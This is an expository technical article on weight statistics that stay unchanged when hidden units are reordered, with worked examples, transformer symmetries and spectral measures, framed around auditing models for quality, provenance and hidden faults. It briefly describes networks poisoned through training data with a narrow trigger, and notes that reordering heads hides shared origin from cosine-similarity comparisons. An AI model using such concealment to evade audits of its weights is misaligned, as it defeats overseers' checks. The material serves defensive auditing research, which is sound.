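# Weight statistics that do not depend on neuron order, and what model auditors can infer from them

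## Why the order of hidden units is arbitrary

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by passing them through layers of units. Units in the inner layers are called hidden units. Each one multiplies the numbers it receives by its incoming weights, adds the products and a constant called its bias, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and sends the result on through its outgoing weights. Training sets the weights and biases, which then determine what the network does. Some auditors therefore study them directly, alongside or instead of running the network on test cases.

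Model auditors usually want to know how good a model is, whether it has a hidden fault, or where it came from. On the first question, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, trained programs to predict the test accuracy of image classifiers from the classifiers' weights. On the second, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, built small networks that screen radiotherapy requests against four written rules, and planted flaws in most of them through the training data. Some networks wrongly sent a request to automated planning instead of to a physicist if the tumour target measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Nusrat and Nusrat then gave a language model the rules and the raw weights, but no data and no way to run code, and asked it to decide whether each network followed the rules.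 On the third question, an auditor might want to know whether someone made the model by training another company's model a little further.

A weight file stores the hidden units of each layer in some order, but that order does not affect what the network computes. This complicates any question an auditor tries to answer from the weights.

### A weight file and a network small enough to check by hand

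Many published models come as files in Hugging Face's safetensors format. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents the layout, which starts with eight bytes giving the length of the header, followed by the header and then the raw numbers. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file. Matrices are stored row by row. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains that an auditor can fetch the header alone to see the arrays and their shapes before downloading any weights. The format names arrays but not their rows, so "unit 7" only means the unit in the seventh row.

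The simplest network with this property has one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ relu(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the column of inputs. The matrix W₁ has one row per hidden unit and one column per input, so each row holds one unit's incoming weights, and the column b₁ holds one bias per hidden unit. Relu replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. W₂ has one row per output and one column per hidden unit, so each column holds one unit's outgoing weights, and b₂ holds one bias per output. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (Kumar and Najan, 2026) uses this form, with four inputs, eight hidden units and three outputs, to test whether language models can work out a network's behaviour from its weights.

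A smaller example has two inputs, three hidden units, one output, and all biases zero. The rows of W₁ are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 3), and W₂ = (1, 2, −1). The arithmetic for the input (1, 1) is below. The letters are labels added for the reader, and the file contains no such labels.

| Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Value after relu | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
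| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 4) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| C | (0, 3) | 3 | −1 | −3 |

The contributions add up to f(1, 1) = 8.

Now suppose someone lists the units in the order C, A, B. The rows of W₁ become (0, 3), (3, 0), (0, 4), and W₂ becomes (−1, 1, 2). The file's stored sequence for W₁ changes from 3, 0, 0, 4, 0, 3 to 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 4. Across both matrices, eight of the nine positions now hold a different number. The header stays the same because no name, type or shape has changed. The output is still 8, now computed as −3 + 3 + 8.

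The agreement holds for every input. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, write a network of this kind as a sum with one term per hidden unit, and in that form there is little left to prove. The example is

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(3x₁) + 2 relu(4x₂) − relu(3x₂)

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Jacobson (2024), in *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry*, puts it plainly: "Nothing's changed except where we've stored things."

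But a unit has to move as a whole. If someone reorders the rows of W₁ but leaves W₂ unchanged, the outgoing weights 1, 2, −1 multiply the values 3, 3, 4, and the output at (1, 1) drops to 5, so the result is a different network. "Reordering", or permutation, therefore always means listing a layer's hidden units in another order and moving each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights with it.

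On a real computer, reordering the hidden units changes the outputs very slightly, because the computer rounds after each addition and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Researchers check that the differences are small enough to be rounding error. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication of earlier work on language models that read weights, reordered the hidden units of trained networks and required the outputs to agree to within 0.00001 on 4,096 random inputs. Kumar and Najan worked at higher precision on 60 image classifiers and found differences no larger than 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

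### Deeper networks, and how many orders there are

In a network with several hidden layers, each layer can be reordered separately. A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere, represents a reordering. Multiplying a matrix by P on the left reorders its rows, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ on the right reorders its columns in the same way. For the order C, A, B above, P has the rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the new first matrix is PW₁, and the new second matrix is W₂Pᵀ.

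Take any layer of a deep network, with weight matrix W and biases b. Let Q be the reordering of the layer below and P the reordering of the layer itself. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, state the general rule:

W becomes P W Qᵀ, and b becomes P b.

Three steps show why this works. The layer below used to output a column of values a, and now outputs Qa, the same values in another order. The new weights turn this into PWQᵀQa + Pb, which equals P(Wa + b) because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Finally, relu acts on each number separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result. The layer therefore outputs the same values as before, reordered by P, and the Pᵀ on the right of the next matrix restores their original order. The same P has to appear in both adjoining matrices. Zhou and colleagues point out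 that using different permutations on the two sides will generally change what the network does, which is the mistake that produced the 5 above. In convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the rule is the same except that it applies to channels instead of units.

A layer of n hidden units can be ordered in n! ways (n factorial, or n × (n − 1) × … × 1). The three units in the example have 3! = 6 orders, and each order gives a different file because no two of the units have the same weights. A layer with exact duplicates has fewer distinct files than orders. For several layers, the total number of orders is the product of the layers' factorials. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) gives the same product as the number of equivalent best solutions of a network just large enough for its task.

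These counts grow quickly with network size. Kumar and Najan's eight-unit networks have 40,320 possible orders each. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives 10^3,498 orders for a network with three layers of 512 units (the product of the three factorials is nearer 10^3,500) and 10^55,109 for the image classifier ResNet50. For comparison, its upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82.

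Ainsworth and colleagues credit this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, 1993) worked out the algebra of reorderings and sign flips for an older type of unit. The notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that statisticians call such weights "un-identified", meaning that even someone who knew the network's output for every possible input could not tell which of the n! files it came from.

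So how does a trained network end up in one particular order? By chance, according to Ainsworth and colleagues, who attribute it to the random seed alone. A training program starts by filling the matrices with random numbers, and those numbers, with the random order of the training data, settle which row will end up doing which job. (This is also why two files that agree in their order can be evidence of a shared origin.)

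### The same freedom in a transformer

The large language models that auditors care most about are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer adds to these numbers twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, a network with one hidden layer much like the example, processes each token by itself. Units can change places within the residual stream, the attention block and the MLP block, under different conditions for each.

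Many current models use a gated MLP, which has two incoming matrices instead of one. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) states that the same reordering must be applied to the rows of gate_proj and up_proj and to the columns of down_proj, which are the array names an auditor would find in the file. The open model Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers with 17,408 MLP units in each, according to the model card from its developer, Qwen. The units in one layer can be ordered in about 10^66,265 ways, and those in all 64 layers in roughly 10^4,240,000 ways.

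The heads in an attention block can be reordered. Each head has its own query, key, value and output weights, and the block adds up the heads' results, so changing their order "only reorders the summands" (Li and Shen, 2026, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*). Individual coordinates are more restricted. Two heads of width four have eight coordinates between them, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but 39,168 of these orders mix coordinates between the heads, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) rules those out as symmetries. In a numerical check in that paper, exchanging just one coordinate between two heads changed the output. Coordinates within a head can still be reordered if the query and key coordinates are reordered together, and likewise the value and output coordinates, although the way a model encodes word position can restrict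 this.

Many models add another constraint by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. In the 16 layers of Qwen3.8-27B that use standard-style attention, 24 query heads share 4 key-value heads, six to each. Query heads can be reordered within their group, and whole groups can be reordered, but a query head cannot move to another group. This leaves 4! × (6!)⁴, or about 6 × 10¹², orders of the heads in each of these layers, compared with about 6 × 10²³ for 24 independent heads.

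Even this limited freedom to reorder is enough to hide the relationship between two models when their weights are compared number by number. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* compares models with further-trained versions of themselves using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The attention weights scored between 0.999 and 1.000. After a random reordering of the heads in the further-trained version, which does not change its behaviour, the scores fell to between 0.07 and 0.15.

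The order of the residual stream's coordinates is just as arbitrary, although they are not hidden units in the sense of the example. However, they cannot be reordered separately in each layer. Each block adds its result to the same list it took its input from, so coordinate 17 in the first layer is still coordinate 17 in the last. *GradMetaNet* (2025) describes this as a tying of symmetries, in which all layers have to share one permutation. Reordering the stream means applying that permutation to the table that turns tokens into numbers, every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, the normalisation constants in between, and the final output matrix. The 5,120 coordinates of Qwen3.8-27B have about 10^16,770 possible orders, counted once for the whole model.

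In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) randomly reordered the residual stream in seven real models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and also flipped signs, one of several other changes that some architectures tolerate. The outputs changed by at most 0.000128. When Sweeney left one kind of bias in its old order in the small model TinyLlama, the outputs changed by 10.1. Sweeney concludes that the question "which neuron is this?" is ill-posed until someone fixes a choice of internal coordinates.

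### Inputs and outputs keep their places

Unlike the hidden units, the input and output units must stay in a fixed order, because whoever supplies the inputs and whoever uses the outputs rely on it. In their rule for deep networks, Ito and colleagues set the permutations of the inputs and outputs to the identity.

Exchanging the two columns of W₁ in the running example changes the function the network computes. At (2, 1) the original network gives 11 and the altered one gives 13. At (1, 1) both give 8 because the two inputs are equal, so an auditor who checked only that point would miss the change. In the networks of Nusrat and Nusrat, the same mistake could affect a patient. Two of the eight inputs are the dose limit set for the spinal cord and the lowest cord dose achievable for that patient's anatomy, and a request must go to a physicist if the limit is below the achievable dose. A network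 with those two columns exchanged would apply the rule backwards.

Some weight-reading programs treat inputs and outputs as if they had no order, because this makes the programs much smaller. Zhou and colleagues built one and judged the assumption "typically too strong", so they added position markers to let the program tell the input columns and output rows apart. In a language model, the inputs and outputs with a fixed order are the tokens in its vocabulary. Qwen3.8-27B has a table with 248,320 rows, and the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines which row belongs to which token. An auditor can therefore look up the row for a given word, but the table's 5,120 columns could be in any order.

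## How to tell whether a statistic depends on unit order

A number computed from a weight file is safe to use in an audit only if it stays the same however someone lists the hidden units. For a statistic s of an incoming matrix W, the condition is

s(PW) = s(W) for every permutation P.

A statistic that meets this condition is order-invariant. In an outgoing matrix the units are columns, so Kumar and Najan write the condition as s(WQ) = s(W) for all permutations Q. For a matrix between two hidden layers, the statistic has to meet both conditions, s(PWQᵀ) = s(W), with P and Q chosen independently. A cross-layer statistic, which uses several matrices, only has to stay the same when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are reordered together.

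A statistic is invariant only if every order of the units leaves it unchanged, so checking one order is not enough. In the running example, the incoming weights of units A, B and C are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 3), and their norms (the square root of the sum of squares) are 3, 4, 3. The order C, B, A also gives 3, 4, 3, so an auditor who tried only that order would wrongly conclude that the list is invariant. The order C, A, B gives 3, 3, 4, so it is not. A real layer has too many orders to try, but a short proof can cover them all. It only needs to show that swapping any two neighbouring units never changes the statistic, whatever the weights are, because a sequence of such swaps can produce any order.

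Reordering the units reorders the list of norms in the same way. This property is called equivariance, t(PW) = P t(W), and most per-unit values have it. Sorting the list removes the dependence on order and gives 4, 3, 3 for all six files. Zhou and colleagues state the general rule that an equivariant step followed by an invariant one is invariant. So an auditor can compute any value for each unit, provided the calculation treats all units alike, and then combine the values in a way that ignores their order.

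### Sums, extremes, sorted lists and polynomials

| Statistic | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms of incoming weights, in file order | 3, 4, 3 | 3, 3, 4 | equivariant |
| The same norms, sorted | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | invariant |
| Sum of incoming weights, for each input | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | invariant |
| Largest and smallest entry of W₁ | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | invariant |
| Median entry of W₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 | invariant |
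| The product W₂W₁ | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | invariant |
| Average norm of the first two units | 3.5 | 3 | depends on order |

Sums are the simplest invariants, and averages are sums divided by a fixed count. Zhou and colleagues proved that if the inputs can also be reordered among themselves, and likewise the outputs, every linear invariant is a weighted sum of the totals of the weight matrices and bias lists. In the example, those totals are 10 for W₁, 2 for W₂ and 0 for each set of biases. Real inputs have a fixed order, so an auditor can also split the total for W₁ into 3 for the first input and 7 for the second.

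Reordering units does not change minima, maxima or quantiles, because these depend only on which values occur and how often. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024) summarised each matrix by its mean, standard deviation and five quantiles in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*. They point out that many changes that alter what the network does also leave these summaries the same. For example, shuffling the individual weights inside a matrix does not change any of the seven numbers.

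Polynomials add up products of weights. The product W₂W₁ is a cross-layer polynomial that multiplies each unit's outgoing weight by its incoming weights and adds the results over the units. Reordering the rows of W₁ as C, A, B without reordering W₂ to match changes W₂W₁ from (3, 5) to (6, −1), but every within-layer invariant in the table stays the same.

In *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025) use polynomials of one matrix to describe a population of trained networks, modelling the matrices with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. For a 10 × 10 matrix, an unrestricted Gaussian has 100 coefficients for single entries and 5,050 for products of two entries. If reordering the units must leave the distribution unchanged, only 2 and 11 remain. This count comes from *Permutation Invariant Gaussian Matrix Models* (2018). Each of the thirteen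 coefficients belongs to a polynomial that one can draw as arrows between points, where an arrow from i to j stands for the entry Wᵢⱼ. One arrow gives either the sum of the diagonal, ΣWᵢᵢ, or the sum of all entries, ΣWᵢⱼ. Two arrows give eleven polynomials, such as ΣWᵢⱼ² and ΣWᵢᵢWⱼⱼ.

Hirst and Ramgoolam trained 1,000 networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of ten units and no biases. They averaged the thirteen polynomials over the 1,000 matrices from one layer, solved for the coefficients, and used the fitted model to predict 39 polynomials of degree three and four. The predictions remained good throughout training, whereas a simpler model that treats the matrix entries as independent fitted poorly once training had begun.

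For an audit, though, the model uses the wrong group of permutations. Its polynomials are invariant when a single permutation σ reorders both the rows and the columns, so that Wᵢⱼ becomes W with indices σ(i) and σ(j). Hirst and Ramgoolam state this assumption, and they left out each network's first matrix because it was not square. In a real network, the rows and columns of a matrix between two hidden layers belong to different layers and can be reordered separately. For example, a matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 1) has a diagonal that adds up to 6. Swapping the two units of the upper layer, along with the matching columns of the next matrix, changes the rows to (0, 1) and (5, 0). The network still computes the same function, but the diagonal now adds up to 0.

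Eight of the thirteen polynomials fail in this way because they match a row number with a column number. The other five are the sum of the entries, the sum of their squares, the sum of the squared row totals, the sum of the squared column totals, and the square of the overall sum. For a single matrix, the square of the overall sum adds no information beyond the sum itself. The eight that fail do little harm in a population of separately trained networks, because the order is random and their averages follow from the other five. But auditors can't reliably infer anything about a single model from them. *String theory mathematics and matrix data analysis* (Ramgoolam, 2026) names rectangular matrices with separate row and column permutations as an extension still to be made.

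Eigenvalues can also depend on unit order. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on detecting hidden faults in models, calls them "fundamentally invariant to row-column permutation of the weights", which is true if rows and columns are reordered in the same way. Swapping only the rows in the two-by-two example changes the eigenvalues from 5 and 1 to √5 and −√5. The singular values remain 5 and 1, and *EinSort* (2026) gives a short proof that singular values stay the same even when rows and columns are reordered independently.

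### Statistics that look safe and are not

A file hash is a short code computed from a file's bytes. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical, but an auditor can infer very little from different hashes. All six orders of the running example have different hashes, and saving the same weights in another number format would also change the hash.

Cosine similarity of flattened weights depends on unit order because it compares two networks position by position. A test can miss this if it reorders both networks in the same way, which leaves the similarity unchanged, so a proper test reorders only one of them. The running example and its C, A, B version compute the same function, but their cosine similarity over both matrices is 11/40, or about 0.28.

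An average over the first hundred units depends on which units come first, as the last row of the table shows on a small scale. Choosing a hundred positions at random with a published seed has the same problem, because reordering changes which units are in those positions. Choosing the hundred units with the largest norms removes the dependence unless there are ties. In the example, B has the largest norm, and A and C tie for second at 3. Many sorting programs leave tied items in file order, so the sum of the top two units' outgoing weights could be 3 or 1, depending on whether A or C comes first in the file.

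In *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) cut a network's flattened weights into 32 consecutive windows and made a histogram of each. They describe the result as robust to different ways of writing the same model. Each histogram ignores the order of the weights inside its window, but reordering the units can move weights from one window to another. With two windows of three numbers, W₁ gives {3, 0, 0} and {4, 0, 3} in the original order, and {0, 3, 3} and {0, 0, 4} in the order C, A, B. In a large layer with similar weights throughout, the histograms might barely change, but they are still not invariant. One of the simpler methods in their comparison used differences between neighbouring weights, which depend on order even more directly. The absolute differences in W₁ add up to 14 in the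 original order and 10 in the order C, A, B.

### The complete invariant of one hidden layer

For a network with one hidden layer, a single object contains everything that does not depend on order. It is the unordered collection of triples (incoming weights, bias, outgoing weights), with any duplicates counted, together with the output biases. The example's triples are

{ ((3, 0), 0, 1), ((0, 4), 0, 2), ((0, 3), 0, −1) }.

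Reordering the units does not change this collection. If two files have the same collection, pairing each triple in the first with an equal triple in the second gives a reordering that turns one file into the other. Any order-invariant statistic, including every one in the table, therefore takes the same value on all files with the same collection, so one can compute it from the collection alone.

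Sorting W₁ and W₂ separately loses information because it breaks up the triples. The sorted rows of W₁ are (0, 3), (0, 4), (3, 0), and the sorted entries of W₂ are −1, 1, 2. You can't tell from these two lists which outgoing weight belongs to which row. The rows and weights can be paired in six ways, and in this example each pairing gives a different function.

Sorting whole triples keeps the information and gives a canonical form, a single agreed way to write all the equivalent files. Cha and colleagues first remove differences of scale, then sort the triples by their first number, using the second to break ties, and so on. For h units, the computation grows only as h log h. All six files of the example sort to C, B, A, so a hash of the sorted file would not depend on unit order.

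However, a tiny change to a weight can greatly alter the sorted file. *A transversality theorem for semi-algebraic sets with application to signal recovery* (2024) notes that this kind of sorting always gives different results for different collections but is not continuous. If C's first weight goes from 0 to 0.001, C moves from first place to second, and most of the numbers in the sorted file change position. Canonical forms therefore suit exact comparisons better than comparisons between a model and a slightly retrained copy.

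Continuous complete invariants exist, but they contain many numbers. *Quantitative Bounds for Sorting-Based Permutation-Invariant Embeddings* (Dym, Wellershoff and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that chooses several directions, computes one weighted sum per unit for each direction, and sorts each resulting list. For n units with d numbers each, n(d − 1) + 1 directions in general position are always enough. The example has n = 3 and d = 4, so ten sorted lists of three numbers are enough. With six lists or fewer, some pair of different networks always produces identical lists, whichever directions one chooses. Polynomials can also form a complete invariant. *Separating Invariants for Two Copies of the Natural $S_n$-Action* (2019) cites a general bound under which some set of 2nd + 1 polynomials is enough, or 25 here.

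Dym and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a continuous complete invariant needs at least nd numbers. In the example, nd is 12, the same as the number of weights and hidden biases in the file. Any shorter list of continuous statistics therefore gives the same values for some networks that are not reorderings of each other.

### Why deep networks are harder to compare

In a network with several hidden layers, the triples no longer have a fixed meaning, because a unit in the second hidden layer has one incoming weight for each unit in the first, and those units have no fixed order either. Comparing two such networks therefore requires finding the reorderings of all hidden layers together. This is a graph-matching problem in which units are nodes, weights are labels on the connections, and the task is to decide whether reordering the hidden units within their layers turns one graph into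 the other.

Exact comparison is usually still easy. The order of the inputs is fixed, so an auditor can sort the units in the first hidden layer by their incoming weights and biases, reorder the columns of the next weight matrix to match, and repeat this for each later layer. This works unless two units in a layer have identical incoming weights and biases.

Finding the best match between two networks that are only similar is much harder. With one hidden layer, the auditor can compare each triple in one network with each triple in the other and find the best pairing in time that grows as n³. With more layers, how well two units match depends on the pairings chosen in the layers above and below. The general form of this task is the quadratic assignment problem, which *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes as NP-hard, meaning that no known fast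 method solves every case. In practice, researchers use approximate methods. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), for example, matches units by their weights or by their responses to data.

### Learned readers

One can also train a weight reader to find useful statistics instead of choosing them by hand. A reader that takes the flattened file has to learn that neuron order does not matter from examples, and it learns this badly. Zhou and colleagues tested whether readers could name the handwritten digit in an image stored in a small network's weights. A standard network reading the flattened weights was right 14.5% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. Adding copies with randomly reordered neurons to its training data raised this to 21.0%. A reader designed so that neuron order cannot affect its answer reached 92.9%.

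Zhou and colleagues call their readers neural functionals. Each layer of a neural functional replaces every weight with a combination of that weight, the totals of its row and column, the matching totals in the neighbouring matrices, and the overall total of each matrix. For the weight 4 that unit B receives from the second input, the totals are B's incoming total (4), the second input's total (7), B's outgoing total (2) and the matrix totals (10 and 2). All weights in a matrix share the same coefficients, so each layer is equivariant. A final sum or average makes the result invariant. Set encoders are simpler. They apply one small network to each unit's triple and add the results. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), later designs extend the approach to recurrent networks and transformers.

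*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) examines what such readers can detect in principle, treating two kinds of target separately. Some quantities depend only on the network's behaviour, such as accuracy on a given test set. Others depend on the weights themselves, such as the sum of their squares, which is order-invariant but can differ between two networks that compute the same function. In the example, doubling A's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves every output unchanged but raises the sum of squares of W₁ from 34 to 61.

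Dayan and colleagues proved that the main equivariant designs can approximate, to any accuracy, any continuous quantity that depends only on a network's behaviour. They cannot do this for every invariant quantity. The counterexample is a pair of networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. Their second matrices have different ranks, so neither network is a reordering of the other, but a design that builds its description of each unit from the unit's neighbours gives the same result for both. The proof also shows that any two networks that no such design can distinguish must compute the same function. If no two units in a layer have equal biases, the designs can approximate all continuous invariant quantities. Dayan and colleagues warn that storing the weights in very few bits makes equal biases more likely.

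These theorems are about what a reader could represent, but training may not find it. Cha and colleagues gave one reader the hidden activations of digit-storing networks in canonical form, along with the outgoing weights and output bias. That is enough information to work out the stored image exactly, but the reader named only 38.7% of the digits correctly. When they did the last step of arithmetic themselves and gave the reader the outputs, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

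A method that uses only a network's outputs does not depend on neuron order, because reordering the neurons does not change the outputs. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, proved that if a family of networks has q parameters and uses smooth functions such as tanh, almost any 2q + 1 test inputs are enough to determine which function a network computes. The example has 13 parameters, so 27 inputs would be enough if tanh replaced relu. With relu, no finite set of inputs is enough, because three relu units can make a bump that is zero everywhere except in a gap between two test inputs, leaving the outputs at those inputs unchanged. A planted fault like the one in Nusrat and Nusrat's clinical networks, active only for tumour targets between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, could fall in such a gap, so there is good reason to examine the weights as well.

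### What a second party needs to recompute a statistic

Suppose two auditors each report the standard deviation of W₁ in the running example. One uses the default in the NumPy library and gets 1.70. The other uses the default in PyTorch and gets 1.86, because PyTorch divides by one less than the number of entries. Both numbers are order-invariant, but neither auditor can confirm the other's result without knowing the formula. A statistic is auditable if a second party can recompute it from the published description, so the description must specify every such choice, including how to break ties.

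The description must specify the matrices used, whether biases are included, and which reorderings should leave the statistic unchanged. *Interfaces and Modules* describes a convenient notation from an earlier family of readers, in which array axes that must be reordered together share an identifier. For example, the hidden-unit axes of a gated MLP's three matrices would share one identifier.

The number format also has to be specified. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores 3.01 as 3.015625, so the square of that weight is about 9.094 instead of 9.060. The precision of the calculation matters too. In the older 16-bit format float16, adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. A sum computed that way can depend on the order of the units even though the formula does not. Auditors can avoid most of this order dependence by converting the stored numbers to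 64-bit format before adding. In their main test, Kumar and Najan gave the readers rounded weights and computed the correct answers from those same weights.

Normalisation gains are easy to overlook. A transformer usually rescales the residual stream before passing it to a block, and multiplies each coordinate by a stored constant called the gain. Someone can multiply the gains into the next matrix and set them all to 1 without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the example's first input had a gain of 2 and the file stored A's weight as 1.5. The sum of squares of W₁ would be 27.25 as stored and 34 with the gain multiplied in. Either convention works if the auditor states it. Eilertsen and colleagues included normalisation weights in the sequence they cut into windows.

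Finally, the two parties need a tolerance, preferably one they agree on before either sees a result. Kumar and Najan set theirs in advance at 0.00001, for both the outputs and the singular values. Cha and colleagues derive a limit on how far rounding the weights can move a network's output. If each of the three nonzero incoming weights in the example is off by at most 0.01 and everything else is exact, the output is off by at most 0.04 for inputs between −1 and 1. An auditor can use such a limit to choose a tolerance based on how much change in the output would matter.

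## Energy and spectral measures of a layer

Totals, quantiles and extremes do not depend on unit order, but they discard most of the information about which weights belong together. Energy and spectral measures keep more of this information, and much of the research on judging models from their weights relies on them.

### Unit, input and total energy

Energy is a sum of squared weights. In an incoming matrix W, the unit energy of a hidden unit is the sum over its row, the input energy of an input is the sum over its column, and the total energy is the sum over the whole matrix. In the running example, the unit energies of A, B and C are 9, 16 and 9, and the input energies are 9 and 16 + 9 = 25. Both sets add up to the total energy, 34.

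Unit energies are the squares of the norms in the earlier table, so they too are invariant only as an unordered list, which is 16, 9, 9 when sorted. Each input energy of the first layer is individually invariant. In deeper layers, the columns belong to the hidden units of the layer below, so the input energies are also invariant only as an unordered list. The total energy is invariant in every layer.

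A unit's energy limits how strongly the unit can respond. If the input vector has length 1, the unit's weighted sum cannot exceed the square root of its energy, which is 4 for unit B. An input's energy describes how the whole layer responds to that input alone. Raising the second input by 1 changes the three weighted sums by (0, 4, 3), a change of length 5.

### Singular values and why reordering leaves them alone

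Real inputs usually change together, so an auditor may want to know how strongly a layer responds to combinations of inputs. In the example, an input (x₁, x₂) gives the weighted sums 3x₁, 4x₂ and 3x₂, and the vector of these sums has squared length 9x₁² + 25x₂². Among inputs of length 1, (0, 1) gives the greatest length, 5, and (1, 0) gives the smallest, 3. These lengths are the singular values of W₁.

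The first singular value of W is the greatest length that Wx can have when x has length 1. The second is the greatest length Wx can have when x is also at right angles to the input that gives the first, and so on. Since the squared length of Wx is xᵀWᵀWx, the squared singular values are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the numbers λ for which WᵀWv = λv for some nonzero v.

The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the input energies. In the example, the other entries are zero because no unit has nonzero weights from both inputs, so the singular values are the square roots of the input energies. Singular values usually differ from these square roots. A layer of two units that both have incoming weights (1, 1) has input energies 2 and 2, but its singular values are 2 and 0.

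The proof of invariance takes one line. If P reorders the hidden units, then

(PW)ᵀ(PW) = WᵀPᵀPW = WᵀW,

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The new matrix has the same WᵀW, and so the same singular values. If the columns are hidden units too, and Q reorders them, WᵀW becomes QWᵀWQᵀ. Whenever WᵀWv = λv, this new matrix turns Qv into λQv, so the eigenvalues are again the same.

The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is the total energy, so 25 + 9 = 34. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, call this sum "spectral energy" and use its square root, about 5.83 in the example, to tell model families apart. Adding up the squared weights gives the same sum without computing any singular values.

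The full spectrum contains more information than the total energy. Shuffling the individual weights of W₁ so that its rows become (3, 3), (4, 0) and (0, 0) leaves the total energy at 34 but changes the singular values to about 5.39 and 2.23.

### Spectral norm, stable rank and participation ratio

The largest singular value, 5 in the example, is the spectral norm. It is the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch an input before adding biases and applying ReLU.

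The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and it is a poor guide to a trained layer because the slightest noise makes every singular value nonzero. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the stable rank instead, which is the total energy divided by the squared spectral norm:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is the number of directions, each as strong as the strongest, that would add up to the layer's total energy. Here it is 34/25 = 1.36, although the rank is 2. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the stable rank as a noise-tolerant measure of a matrix's effective dimensionality.

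The participation ratio of a list of energies is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the length of the list if all energies are equal, and 1 if only one is nonzero. For the unit energies it is 34² / (81 + 256 + 81) = 1156/418, or about 2.77, so the energy is spread almost evenly over the three units. For the squared singular values it is 1156 / (625 + 81), or about 1.64. The stable rank compares the total energy with the energy in the largest direction, whereas the participation ratio also depends on how the rest of the energy is distributed.

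Martin and Mahoney followed such measures while training a small image classifier with hidden layers of 512 units. In one layer, the total energy barely changed, but a few singular values grew well beyond the rest, which roughly doubled the squared spectral norm and halved the stable rank. An auditor who looked only at the total energy would have missed this change. The entropy of the spectrum, another measure of spread that equals 1 when all singular values are equal, fell only from about 0.92 to just below 0.91.

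### Rotations change the unit energies but not the spectrum

The proof above uses only the fact that PᵀP is the identity, which is true of every rotation (here including reflections). A rotation of the hidden units replaces each unit's incoming weights with a mixture of all the units' incoming weights. A reordering is the special case in which each unit takes on the weights of a single unit, unchanged.

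If we keep A from the example and replace B with 0.8B + 0.6C and C with 0.8C − 0.6B, the rows become (3, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 0).

| Measure | Running example | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit energies, sorted | 16, 9, 9 | 25, 9, 0 |
| Input energies | 9, 25 | 9, 25 |
| Total energy | 34 | 34 |
| Singular values | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Stable rank | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Participation ratio of unit energies | 2.77 | 1.64 |
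| Participation ratio of squared singular values | 1.64 | 1.64 |

One unit now has no incoming weights, and an auditor could not detect this from the singular values. The spectrum therefore gives less information than the unit energies about how energy is divided among units.

This matters because rotations, unlike reorderings, usually change what a network computes, even with the outgoing weights rotated to match. Relu acts on each unit separately, so mixing two units before Relu can give a different result from mixing them after it. For example, replacing A and C with (A + C)/√2 and (C − A)/√2, and rotating the outgoing weights to match, changes the output at (1, 0) from 3 to 0.

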